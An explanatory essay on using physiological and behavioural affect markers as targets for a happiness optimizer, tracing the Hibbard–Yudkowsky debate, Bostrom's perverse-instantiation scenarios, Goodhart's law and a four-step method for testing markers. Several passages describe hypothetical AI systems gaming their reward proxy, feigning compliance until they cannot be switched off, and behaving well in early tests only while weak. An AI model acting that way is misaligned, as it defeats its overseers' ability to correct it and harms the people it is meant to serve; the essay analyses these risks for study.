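# Physiological and behavioral affect markers as targets for a happiness optimizer

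## Affect markers and the proposal to have a machine maximize them

Affect is the felt side of mood and emotion. Psychologists commonly describe it by its valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and its arousal, which runs from calm to activated. Contentment is pleasant and calm, while panic is unpleasant and activated. The usual way to learn about someone's affect is to ask, but asking interrupts people, they forget how they felt or shade their answers, and nobody will fill in a questionnaire every minute of the day. Researchers and companies therefore use affect markers, bodily or behavioral measurements used to estimate affect without asking the person.

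Six kinds of marker recur in this work. Cortisol is a hormone that the adrenal glands release more of under stress, and laboratories measure it in saliva, blood, urine or hair. Heart-rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats, which tends to be larger at rest and smaller under strain. In facial expression coding, a trained observer or a program scores movements of the face, such as raised lip corners or a lowered brow. Tone of voice covers pitch, loudness, speed and vocal quality. Sentiment analysis rates spoken or written words as positive or negative. Smartphone traces are a phone's records of movement, location, calls and screen use, from which researchers try to infer mood.

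Most of these readings describe a moment or a day, whereas experienced wellbeing is how good or bad a person's moments feel to them, added up over time. A drug that gives someone one wonderful hour and then a miserable week lowers their experienced wellbeing, but a marker measured during that hour alone will show only the improvement.

A target is the quantity that builders design or reward a system to raise or lower. A happiness optimizer is any system, present or hypothetical, that searches for actions that improve a measure of happiness. The term covers a phone app that tries different messages and keeps the ones users answer cheerfully. It also covers superintelligent machines, which were still imaginary when they first made people worry about such targets.

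The worry is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone makes it a target. Suppose an employer notices that staff who walk more are healthier, and offers a bonus for ten thousand steps a day on a fitness tracker. One employee clips the tracker to the dog. Another paces the kitchen at midnight on a sore knee. Both step counts rise, and the employer can no longer judge anyone's health from step counts, which were good evidence before the bonus.

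### Hibbard's proposal

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed that signs of happiness should become the basic values of intelligent machines. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the journal *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) expected people to build such machines within about a hundred years and asked what would keep them friendly. He rejected the best-known answer, Isaac Asimov's three laws for fictional robots from 1942, because he thought laws were ambiguous and took judgment to apply. He also worried that a super-intelligent machine might look for loopholes in the laws governing its behavior.

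Hibbard preferred to work on the machine's goals. His model of intelligence was reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions and comes to favor the ones that bring reward, so the choice of reward shapes what it pursues. Under his plan, engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex ones, as a kind of inborn emotion, so that human happiness reinforced whatever the machine had just done and human unhappiness discouraged it. Such a machine would be a happiness optimizer with a set of behavioral affect markers as its target.

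Hibbard wanted the machine to also learn to predict future happiness and count those predictions as reward, so that it would not pursue only immediate smiles. Predictions of health, wealth and other measures of quality of life would count too. He warned against reducing everything to a single number, because a machine that maximized average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. His model was the love of a mother, who values each child and puts her effort where a child needs it.

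In a companion paper, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard compared the scheme to democracy, which rests on trusting people to be the best judges of their own interests. The difficulty he saw in reinforcement learning was that rewards often arrive long after the action that earned them, with many other actions in between, so the learner needs a simulator of the world to connect the two. He thought a machine with a good enough simulator would weigh immediate gratification against long-term happiness much as people do for themselves. He was far less worried about recognizing happiness, and wrote that learning to read it in faces and voices "should not be difficult," even for relatively simple machines.

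### Drugs, mannequins and smiley faces

The first serious criticism came in May 2003 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had challenged supporters of AI regulation to name one specific, enforceable rule that would help. Hibbard (2003) posted a draft rule to the list. It required any learning machine above a certain speed, which he guessed at 10^15 operations per second, to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. Experts in human behavior would train an algorithm to recognize this happiness, again from facial expressions, voices and body language.

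Yudkowsky replied the same day that "Euphoride", an imaginary drug that makes people euphoric, would satisfy the rule, and so would quintillions of tiny mannequins. He added that nobody would see the problem coming, because the machine would appear to work for as long as it lacked the physical means to replace people with mannequins or calculated that it would lose the fight if it tried.

Hibbard (2003), replying on the list the next day, said that this described a reflex and had nothing to do with intelligence. He argued that an intelligent mind uses a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions. Such a model would connect human happiness with a loving family, food and shelter, exercise, freedom, friends and a meaningful vocation, and unhappiness with drug addiction, loneliness, hunger and abuse. He pointed out that babies begin with simple values about warmth, milk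 and smiles, which grow into a rich attachment to the mother as the baby's mind learns. He said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but that he never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. He also thought the objection was too broad, since a critic could raise it against any values tied to things a machine can observe.

A planner that looks years ahead will predict the misery after a drug's high and avoid the drug. Looking ahead does much less to prevent an action that keeps the marker high permanently. Hibbard's planner adds up predicted readings of faces, voices and bodies, so if some treatment kept people smiling for forty years, a longer horizon would make it score better. Hibbard's example of his wife includes his care for her, which the draft rule left out. The sound of her voice is his evidence of how she is, whereas the rule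 defines the machine's value as whatever the recognizer scores as happy.

Yudkowsky returned to the proposal in a book chapter that he circulated as a draft in June 2006 and later published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2008). The draft retold a possibly apocryphal story about a neural network meant to detect camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead, because the weather happened to differ between the two sets of photographs. Yudkowsky then asked whether a network that had learned to recognize smiling faces would put a tiny smiley-face picture in the same class, and whether a superintelligence with that network as its values would tile the galaxy with molecular smileys.

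Hibbard thought the image absurd. In his first response to the draft, Hibbard (2006) argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a system that recognizes faces, voices and body language better than any human, and that a smiley will not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by assuming a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a cartoon from a face. The objection has some force. A machine could hardly outmaneuver the whole human race without an excellent grasp of which objects are people, and, as Hibbard noted, even the simple neural networks of 2006 could learn to separate smileys from faces. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) still reports the objection, along with later critics who think counting smileys can hardly be a mark of intelligence.

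Yudkowsky (2006) replied in a message to the list that the fault did not lie with one primitive network. A network the size of a galaxy, trained on the same pictures, could also have learned to recognize the weather. The result looks foolish only to someone who already knows what the programmers wanted. He also argued that training would miss the problem because a young AI cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody gets the chance to tell it that they do not count. Once it can make them, correction comes too late, because a vast number of tiny smiling faces outweigh a few frantic human frowns.

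The fullest statement of the disagreement is in the message of June 15 in which Hibbard (2006) answered Yudkowsky point by point. Yudkowsky had distinguished telling two things apart from classifying them correctly. He wrote that a superintelligence can of course tell a smiley from a smiling human, since any program can detect that the two images differ, but that what matters is how it classifies them. He imagined a training set in which smiles are labeled positive and dogs, cats, boats and cars are labeled negative. When the machine later encounters galaxies, nanofactories and smileys, it can group the smileys with the smiles or with everything else, and either choice is consistent with every label it has seen. The pictures don't determine which choice is right. That information has to come from the person who wanted the classification, and greater computing power does not supply it.

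Hibbard replied that people solve this problem constantly. They agree on most classifications, well enough to know what other people mean, and almost all agree that a molecular smiley is not a human being. He argued that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn where they draw the lines. He had already changed his design along these lines in 2004. In the newer version, one set of learning processes keeps learning to recognize people and their happiness, and is rewarded when those people agree with it. A second set learns how to act, and is rewarded when the first set recognizes happiness. Hibbard now repudiated the fixed, hard-wired recognizer of 2001 and wrote that he would intervene if anyone set out to build a superintelligence from it. Yudkowsky objected that rewarding agreement had the same flaw, because the machine could fill the world with molecular speakers chirping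 "Yes! Good job!"

In the dispute over pictures and mannequins, Hibbard was right that continued feedback from people supplies some of the missing information, and a recognizer that keeps learning is harder to fool than one that has stopped. But Yudkowsky's concern remains, because an optimizer that searches hard for high scores is in effect also searching for the recognizer's remaining mistakes. A system that has become powerful may be able to exploit one before anybody corrects it.

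### When the smile is real

In June 2006, Robin Lee Powell, another member of the list, raised the possibility that the machine would find the pleasure centers in people's brains and simply leave them switched on. Better recognition of people would not prevent this, because the people involved are real. Hibbard (2006) replied by citing psychology's distinction between hedonic wellbeing, which concerns pleasure, and eudaimonic wellbeing, which concerns living well. He said the machine's goal should be the "expression of long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure." People recognize that kind of satisfaction in others who are physically and socially active, have love and meaningful work in their lives, and share curious and intelligent conversation. Someone with permanently stimulated pleasure centers does not show these signs. Powell objected that he cared about what people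 say they want, while the machine's only goal was to make them happy. Hibbard answered that what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions, and that their whole way of living is such an expression.

This is Hibbard's best reply, because it widens the target from a smile to the conduct of an entire life. A decade of friendship, work and conversation is much harder to fake than a grin. But the reply shifts the target somewhat from experienced wellbeing to life satisfaction, and the two can differ, since a person can judge that their life is going well and still have many bad hours. The machine still works from expressions. A miserable person can go to work, see friends and tell everyone that things are fine, and people who know them well may miss it. Hibbard's standard is agreement with human observers, so a machine that matches their judgment perfectly will misread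 the same faces they do.

The exchange between Hibbard and Yudkowsky thus mixes two failures. A fooled recognizer reports happiness where there is only a mannequin, a drawing or a loudspeaker. In a marker-only change, the marker changes without a matching improvement in experienced wellbeing. This can happen even when the instrument works perfectly, as when software correctly scores a living person's raised lip corners but the person feels no better or feels worse. The fitness trackers show both failures. The tracker on the dog counts steps that no employee took. The tracker on the employee with the sore knee counts correctly, but the employer is wrong to infer health from the steps.

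The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the second failure in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a retelling by the academic John Danaher for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, programmers give a machine the final goal of making people smile, expecting it to tell jokes. The machine instead paralyzes everyone's facial muscles into a permanent beaming smile, because this takes less effort. If the programmers ruled out direct interference with those muscles, the machine would stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they changed the goal to making people happy, it would put electrodes into the brain's pleasure centers. Bostrom calls this pattern perverse instantiation, meaning that the machine achieves the goal as its programmers wrote it, but in a way they did not foresee and would have hated.

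A frozen grin is a caricature, and Hibbard could fairly say that any competent recognizer of happiness would notice something wrong with it. But each repair in Bostrom's scenario blocks only one way of producing the smile and leaves the others open. The scenario also answers the objection that a superintelligence would know better. It might understand that the programmers did not mean paralysis and still pursue the goal they gave it. It would use its knowledge of what they meant mainly to appear to comply until they could no longer switch it off.

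In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore examined the smiley-face argument and thought that such stories rest on a strange definition of "intelligence." He saw no difficulty in adding code that halts a plan whenever it departs from what the programmers now say they intended. That may well be good engineering, but it requires consulting people, and affect markers were attractive because they made that unnecessary.

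Bostrom (2014), in an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, also described how a target can pass every early test. A machine has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can only do this by giving helpful answers, showing a delightful personality and making money. As it becomes more capable, it does all this better and the sponsor trusts it more. Then it becomes capable enough to make the sponsor happy by implanting electrodes. The early record was genuine, but it provides little evidence of how the machine will behave once it has more ways to make the sponsor happy.

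The imagined cases differ in what they do to the people involved, as a comparison makes clear.

| What the machine does | Does the recognizer make a mistake? | What happens to experience |
|---|---|---|
| Builds mannequins or smiley faces | Yes, there is no person to read | Nobody is there to have any |
| Gives people a euphoria drug | No | Better at first, and afterwards it depends on the drug |
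| Freezes faces into a smile | No, if its job is to detect smiles | The same or worse |
| Stimulates the brain area that moves the face | No, if its job is to detect smiles | The same or worse |
| Puts electrodes in the pleasure centers | No | More pleasure, by a means the person may not want |

Bostrom's electrode example is awkward for anyone who cares only about how moments feel. He supposes that the electrodes would delight the sponsor, so the marker and the feeling rise together, and anyone who objects has to argue that people want more from life than pleasure. That dispute is about values, but whether smiles, cortisol or a cheerful voice can change without any improvement in feeling is a factual question, and it is pressing even without a superintelligence.

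All of these scenarios are untested thought experiments, and Danaher himself could not decide how seriously to take such remote possibilities. But paralysis and brain implants are only the extreme end of a familiar range. A shop assistant smiles at customers on a bad day because the job requires it. Some drugs affect hormones and the heart much more than mood. Commercial voice systems optimized for positive expressions already exist, and optimization can lead them to ways of sounding pleasant that get pleasant replies, without any nanotechnology. Anyone considering a marker as a target therefore first needs an experiment to determine whether something can move the marker while experience stays the same or worsens.

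## How to test a marker before making it a target

The tester first chooses a measure of experience, then checks how closely the marker follows it when nobody is trying to change either. Third, the tester changes the marker on purpose and observes what happens to the measure. Finally, the tester judges how strong the evidence is. A marker that passes the second step may be a good research instrument, but it also needs to pass the third before it is used as a target.

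### Step 1: Choose a yardstick for experience

Experience sampling means asking people several times a day how they feel at that moment. In *Moment-to-Moment Transfer of Positive Emotions in Daily Life*, participants wore a wristwatch that beeped at an unpredictable moment in each of ten 90-minute blocks between 7:30 a.m. and 10:30 p.m., for five or six days in a row. After each beep they rated their mood on seven-point scales and wrote down the time. The researchers discarded reports made more than 15 minutes after the beep. People can't choose when to report if the beeps are unpredictable, and the time limit gives them little time to forget how they felt.

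The choice of words in a questionnaire also matters. Participants in *Misremembering Solitude* rated eight words from 0 to 10 to complete the sentence "At this moment, I feel". The words included energized, calm, irritated and lonely, so they covered pleasant and unpleasant states at high and low arousal. A questionnaire that asked only about feeling energized would miss the benefit of a treatment that left people drowsy and content.

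The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and four colleagues developed a cheaper method, the day reconstruction method. *As cold as a fish?* explains that participants first divide the previous day into episodes, such as eating breakfast or commuting, and note what they were doing and when each episode began and ended. They write this diary knowing that they won't have to show it to anyone, then rate how they felt in each episode. Rebuilding the whole day first keeps them from rating only its most memorable parts.

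The start and end times are useful because experienced wellbeing adds up over time. Someone who spent three hours feeling 4 out of 10 and one hour feeling 8 averaged 5 over the four hours, but the unweighted average of the two episodes is 6. However, day reconstruction relies on day-old memories. Schneider, Junghaenel and colleagues compared momentary reports, end-of-day diaries and day reconstruction in 90 people aged 50 or over because it was unclear whether researchers could use them interchangeably to track how emotions fluctuate (*Comparability of Emotion Dynamics Derived From Ecological Momentary Assessments*, 2020). A tester should therefore use one method for the whole study.

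Reliability is the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from real differences rather than random noise, on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers usually estimate it from how closely the answers to several questions about the same feeling agree. In *Social Mismatch and Affective Wellbeing*, the reliability of positive affect was 0.83 for telling people apart and 0.74 for detecting changes within one person, and the figures for negative affect were 0.80 and 0.68. In *Cooking for others is food for the soul*, a two-question happiness scale reached 0.98 between people but 0.70 within a person. Within-person reliability was higher with nine questions in *Emotional synchrony in family networks is linked to adolescent well-being*, where the figures for positive affect were 0.97 between people and 0.86 within a person.

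Self-reports are thus better for showing who is happier than for showing when one person became happier, and a happiness optimizer needs the second kind of information. But the noise is manageable. A marker that followed feeling perfectly would have a correlation of about √0.70, or 0.84, with a report of reliability 0.70, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. If a marker's correlation with reports is only 0.2, random noise in the answers cannot be the main reason it is so low. Reliability does not detect bias, because answers can still agree with one another when everyone in a study adds two points to please the researchers.

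#### Is a self-report only another marker?

A skeptic can object that ticking a box on a questionnaire is behavior, just as smiling is. *Piecing together the puzzle of emotional consciousness* describes a view that bodily and behavioral responses can indicate feeling in animals, infants and patients who cannot speak, and notes that some researchers consider these responses the only readout of raw experience. If so, it is unclear why we should trust the questionnaire over the facial expression when they conflict.

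People do misreport their feelings, as the objection says, but an honest answer to "how do you feel?" is at least an attempt to describe the feeling. Smiles and heart rate can change for other reasons, as when people smile to greet a neighbor or their hearts speed up on the stairs. *Piecing together the puzzle* reports converging research on animals and humans showing that even defensive behavior under threat is flexible rather than fixed. Researchers mostly validated affect markers by comparing them with what people reported, so someone who rejects the reports as worthless also loses most of the evidence for the markers. Nobody can make that comparison for an infant or a patient who cannot communicate, so the uncertainty is greater.

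A tester who says that "experience stayed flat" should mean that repeated reports, from people with no reason to distort them, did not improve by more than a stated amount. The tester should choose that amount in advance and recruit enough people to detect it. By the usual statistical conventions, a study that compares two groups of *n* people each can reliably detect an average difference of about 2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the typical distance between a score and the average). That is 0.89 with 20 people in each group and 0.40 with 100. A small study that finds no change may therefore have missed an improvement that most participants would have welcomed. The tester can claim that experience stayed flat only if the whole range of plausible effects lies below the smallest improvement worth having.

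The action under test can also change how people answer. An app that praises cheerful replies will get more of them, whether or not anyone feels better. The safest arrangement is to have someone else collect the reports where the system optimizing the marker can't access or reward them.

### Step 2: Measure how closely the marker follows feeling

Even if happy people usually smile, a smiling person may not usually be happy. In *Inferring Psychological Significance From Physiological Signals* (1990), the psychologists John Cacioppo and Louis Tassinary describe this problem for bodily signals in general. An experimenter who makes people happy and records their smiles learns the probability of a smile given happiness. Someone who uses smiles as a marker of happiness needs the probability of happiness given a smile, which also depends on how common happiness is and how often people smile for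 other reasons.

Some invented frequencies for 1,000 moments at a shop counter show how far apart the two can be.

| | Smiling | Not smiling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not happy | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The staff smile in 160 of their 200 happy moments (80%), but only 160 of their 400 smiles (40%) come with happiness. In symbols, P(happy | smile) = P(smile | happy) × P(happy) / P(smile) = 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.4. A smile is still informative, since it raises the chance of happiness from 20% to 40%. If the same people were at a wedding where 80% of moments are happy, and they smiled as often in happy and unhappy moments as they do at work, 91% of their smiles would come with happiness. Anyone who validates a smile detector at weddings and then uses it in shops will therefore badly overestimate how happy the staff are.

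The tester must also decide whether to compare different people or follow each person over time. A between-person comparison shows whether people with higher marker readings feel better than other people. A within-person correlation shows how closely the marker and the feeling rise and fall together in one person. A system that acts on one person at a time needs the within-person relationship, and the between-person relationship can have the opposite sign. For example, skilled typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners, but any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. A manager who saw only the comparison across typists might try to reduce errors by telling everyone to type faster.

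#### What studies of coherence have found

Coherence is psychologists' term for the tendency of feeling, behavior and physiology to change together during an emotion. Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues (2024), in *Coherence of emotional response systems*, reviewed two decades of research on it and described two rival theories. According to the first, a central mechanism such as fear produces the feeling, the pounding heart and the running away, so all three should occur together. According to the second, each response deals with its own part of the situation. Someone facing a charging bear needs to run and needs a fast heart to do it, while someone who sees a bear at the zoo may feel some fear with hardly any bodily reaction. Mauss and colleagues argue that sensible versions of both theories predict only loose coupling. The second theory is more worrying for anyone choosing a target, because it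 gives no reason to expect the coupling to hold when a machine changes the situation.

The within-person results, mostly from volunteers watching emotional films in a laboratory, fit this prediction.

| Samples | Feeling and behavior | Feeling and physiology |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.49 on average, from 0.13 to 0.74 | 0.28 on average, from 0.09 to 0.43 |
| Cyprus | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Japan | 0.30 | 0.53 |

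The American figures are averages of five studies for behavior and seven for physiology, and each of the other rows comes from a single study. Mauss's own 2005 experiment shows the same ordering. She and her colleagues recorded people's feelings, facial expressions and bodily responses second by second during a film that made them first amused and then sad. Facial expressions matched feelings closely, and bodily responses matched them only modestly.

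Correlations of this size are respectable in psychology. Mauss and colleagues point out that parents and teachers describing the same child's problems often agree at about 0.30 or less. The team did not correct its correlations for measurement noise, but if the ratings had a reliability of 0.70, correcting for that would raise 0.28 only to about 0.33.

These averages have a more serious problem as a guide to choosing a target. Mauss and colleagues combined the studies using absolute values, which drop the plus and minus signs. If one person's heart rate correlates with pleasure at 0.3 and another's at −0.3, the average strength is 0.3 but the average correlation is zero. Ignoring the sign is reasonable when asking whether body and feeling are linked at all, but a target has a direction, so the sign is essential. In the Japanese study, the results looked quite different once the researchers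 kept the signs.

The sign may also vary from person to person. In an experiment by Petrova and colleagues (2021), which the review describes, 279 American adults did a stressful task and then a writing exercise. For each person, the researchers calculated a slope relating heart rate to negative feelings. The average slope was 1.26, with a standard deviation of 1.89. If the slopes follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the participants had a negative slope, meaning their hearts beat more slowly when they felt worse. Some of that spread must be noise, because the researchers asked about feelings only three times.

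Another difficulty is that bodily signals often track arousal better than valence. Rattel and colleagues (2020) showed 15 film clips to 44 Austrian students and found that sweating correlated at 0.57 with how excited the students felt but only at 0.22 with how pleasant they felt. Heart rate and a measure of heart-rate variability had almost no correlation with pleasantness. Other studies report much stronger correlations, including one of −0.90 between pleasantness and activity in the muscle that lowers the brow, from a 1993 experiment with 64 students and 42 pictures. But that figure is based on average reactions to sets of pictures ordered by pleasantness, not on reactions to particular pictures. Averaging removes most of the noise that would affect a system reading one face at one moment.

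#### Who is hardest to read

Coherence, meaning how closely physiology follows reported emotion, varies with circumstances and between people. Brown, Van Doren and colleagues (2020), in *Coherence between subjective experience and physiology in emotion*, tested 63 people and found it highest during the most intense film. It was also higher in people who said they rarely hide their emotions and in those who reported greater wellbeing. The correlation with wellbeing might mean that coherence is good for people or that contented people are more coherent. Either way, physiological markers would be less accurate for people with lower wellbeing, which is a problem for a happiness optimizer because their unhappiness matters most. Similarly, in a larger experiment by Sommerfeldt and colleagues (2019), with 1,065 American adults doing stressful tasks, heart rate followed reported stress less closely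 in people with more symptoms of depression and anxiety.

Pressure on a marker can weaken its connection to the feeling it tracks. Dan-Glauser and Gross (2013) showed pictures to 37 women, who turned a dial to report how they felt. The researchers told them to suppress their expressions during some pictures and their bodily reactions during others. Coherence between feelings, expressions and bodily reactions was lower under both instructions than when the women simply watched. In a second experiment with another 37 women, asking them to accept their feelings did not lower coherence. The drop under suppression is a small-scale example of Goodhart's law, produced by a simple instruction with no reward at stake.

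The evidence is thinner outside the laboratory. *Capturing emotion coherence in daily life* followed 25 people for four weeks with wearable sensors and repeated questions. According to Mauss and colleagues, participants' heart rate and skin sweating rose when they reported feeling more awake and active. But a delighted person and a frightened person could both truthfully report feeling extremely awake and active, so the result does little to validate a measure of happiness.

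It is also hard to identify a specific emotion from bodily signals. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) pooled 202 laboratory studies to test whether anger, fear and other emotions each have their own pattern of activity in the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart, sweat glands and other organs. Lisa Feldman Barrett, who took part in that work, writes in *Variation is the norm*, a note to her book on emotion, that four such meta-analyses found no consistent and specific fingerprints. Bodily responses to the same emotion vary from one occasion to another, even in the same person. These findings count against buying a general-purpose detector, but they don't rule out one trained on a single person over a long time, because laboratory emotions are mild and pooling many studies could hide patterns that are stable within one person.

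Recent researchers start from similar expectations. The introduction to *Emotional Coherence Under Hypoxia and Aging* describes coherence as typically modest and dependent on context, and the evidence for systematic differences between emotions as limited and mixed.

### Step 3: Change the marker and watch experience

Even if it goes well, step 2 doesn't show what will happen when someone deliberately changes the marker. Suppose the shop manager orders the counter staff to smile at all times. Now all 1,000 moments include a smile, and 200 of them are happy, as before. Seeing a smile used to double the chance that an employee was happy, but now it gives no information about whether they are.

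What a push does depends on why the marker and the feeling went together in the first place.

- The marker may be an effect of the feeling, as laughter usually is of amusement. A good joke improves both. Paying someone to laugh produces the sound and leaves the amusement where it was.
- The marker may be a cause of the feeling. If a pounding heart makes a speaker more anxious, slowing it should bring some relief, whatever the method, provided that the method does no harm of its own.
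- The two may share a cause. Perhaps a good night's sleep improves both someone's mood and the readings from their heart. Another good night will then help with both, while a drug that acts only on the heart will improve only the readings.

All of these arrangements can produce the same correlation, and most real markers probably involve more than one. An experiment can tell them apart, while longer observation will not do so reliably. The tester randomly assigns people to the action or to a comparison condition, confirms that the marker moved, and compares the groups' reports of experience. Where possible, neither the participants nor the people questioning them should know who was in which group. The study should also last longer than the action's immediate effects.

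#### An example with a correlation of 0.3

Suppose a marker has a correlation of 0.3 with wellbeing, close to the American average for physiology, and both follow bell curves. The top 1% of naturally occurring marker readings starts 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and averages 2.67. The expected wellbeing of people with those readings is 0.3 × 2.67 = 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, a substantial margin.

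If a system finds an action that moves only the marker and applies it to ordinary people until their readings rise by 2.67, their wellbeing does not improve. Anyone who looks only at the readings will see the same 2.67 in both cases, and may expect the 0.80 in wellbeing that came with it before.

If the marker is an effect of feeling, one standard deviation of extra wellbeing raises it by only 0.3. Reaching 2.67 solely by making people happier would therefore require an improvement of 8.9 standard deviations, which is more than any life offers. Other influences account for 91% of the marker's variation (1 − 0.3² = 0.91), and a system that searches widely will find them. If the action it chooses also makes people slightly less comfortable, say by lowering wellbeing 0.1 standard deviations for each one added to the marker, they end up 0.27 worse off even though the marker has reached 2.67.

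#### The heart drugs that worked on the marker

Medicine has long experience with this problem. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Surrogates are attractive because a trial can measure them in weeks, while strokes and deaths may take years to occur.

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors with frequent premature beats (extra, early heartbeats) were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed those beats. But according to *Preliminary report* (1989), an early publication from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), nobody knew whether the drugs reduced the risk. The trial enrolled survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Doctors first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's premature beats, then randomly assigned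 the patient to that drug or a placebo. The trial therefore measured survival in patients for whom the drug had been shown to change the marker.

Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). That is roughly one additional death for every 21 people treated. In *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, Pratt and Moye reported that deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, rose 3.6-fold in the preliminary results. Nonfatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were about equally common in both groups, so watching for milder side effects would have given little warning.

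The investigators then studied a third drug, moricizine, and stopped that part early too. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that they stopped because too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug, and there seemed to be little chance of showing a long-term benefit. The beats had been a real warning sign, but suppressing them with these drugs did not remove the danger.

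In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when a surrogate can replace the true outcome. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and once the surrogate is known, the treatment must give no further information about the outcome: P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*), where *Z* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *T* the true outcome. All of the treatment's effect on the outcome has to show up in the surrogate. The surrogate in CAST, the number of premature heartbeats, failed this criterion badly. If the risk of death had depended only on that number, with fewer beats meaning lower risk, the treated patients would have died less often than the untreated ones, but they died more often.

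For an affect marker, *Z* is the system's action, *S* is the marker's reading and *T* is experienced wellbeing. Suppose two groups both score 7 on a smile meter. One has been watching comedians and rates its mood at 6 out of 10, while the other is earning a dollar per smile and rates its mood at 4. Mood still depends on the system's action when the score is the same, so the score fails Prentice's criterion.

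The criterion is hard to satisfy. A small study may find no leftover effect of the treatment because it had too few participants to detect one. Comparing people with equal readings also loses some of the protection of random assignment, because those who reached a 7 without help may differ from those who needed a dollar. And the result holds only for the action tested, so a marker may satisfy the criterion for comedy but fail it for cash. A happiness optimizer keeps looking for new actions, and each one can change the marker without changing experience, in a way that earlier trials never tested.

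#### Which kinds of Goodhart failure apply

"Goodhart's law" is a loose label for several mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four, all of which can affect a marker.

Regressional Goodhart is the gap between 2.67 and 0.80 in the example above. Choosing the highest readings also selects cases where luck and other influences raised the reading, so the true goal improves less than the marker does. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any imperfect measure. It is the mildest kind of Goodhart effect, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends correcting for it with ordinary probability ("just use Bayes!"), which here means expecting 0.80.

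Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search reaches values where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge, which may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Among ordinary people, more smiling may go with more pleasure, but someone who smiles without a break for a week is probably performing or ill. *Embedded Agency* calls this kind especially frightening because behavior can change sharply with little or no warning. A tester can reduce the risk by forbidding the system to push the marker beyond the range observed in the people studied.

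Causal Goodhart comes from the intervention itself and can happen even to someone who understands the system perfectly. Its simplest form is metric manipulation, in which someone sets the measure directly, as when a teacher changes grades without teaching anything or people are paid to laugh. Someone can also intervene on a link between the goal and the measure. Feelings move the facial muscles, and the muscles determine the score, so Bostrom's paralyzing machine breaks the connection between feeling and score by acting on the muscles. Acting on a shared cause is a milder form. Better sleep may improve both mood and the marker, but once everyone sleeps well, differences in sleep no longer make the two correlate, and further gains in the marker are weaker evidence of better mood.

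In adversarial Goodhart, people manipulate the measure to serve their own goals. The standard illustration is a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, in which the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. People can manipulate affect markers without malice. An employee whose bonus depends on a cheerful voice will learn to produce one, and a tired user may learn to answer "great!" because it makes the app stop asking.

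How bad the outcome gets depends partly on how the errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the distinction depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. Suppose that one reading in a hundred comes from a loose sensor and exceeds every genuine reading, regardless of how the wearer feels. The top 1% then consists entirely of loose sensors, and its average wellbeing is 0 instead of 0.80. If the false readings occur because wearers are thrashing in distress, the top 1% is worse off than average. The overall correlation may reveal little of either problem because it is calculated on mostly ordinary readings.

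### Step 4: Grade the evidence

Direct evidence, the strongest grade, comes from a study that changed the marker and measured experience in the same people. In some experiments, for example, researchers block part of the body's stress response and then ask people how stressed they feel. CAST is the medical equivalent, but it measured survival instead of experience. Direct evidence can still be weak if the study was small or short, or if participants guessed which treatment they had received.

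Evidence is indirect when an action's effects on the marker and on experience were measured in separate studies. For example, one study may find that a drug slows patients' hearts, and another that it leaves students' moods unchanged. Together, these results suggest that the drug changes only the marker, but the patients may have taken twice the dose for ten times as long, and the drug might have relieved their anxiety. The tester should check that the two studies used similar people, doses and durations, and should treat the conclusion as provisional even if they did.

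Everything else is conjecture, including thought experiments and arguments from how the body works. Bostrom's paralyzed smile is a conjecture, and so is the hope that a machine trained to make people look happy will learn to befriend them. A conjecture can be a good reason to run an experiment, or to hold off on making a marker a target until someone has run one. If the only evidence is correlational, claims about what an intervention would do are also conjecture, however many people took part. For example, comparing a smartwatch's stress score with wearers' own reports tests whether the score follows feeling (step 2), but not what lowering the score would do.

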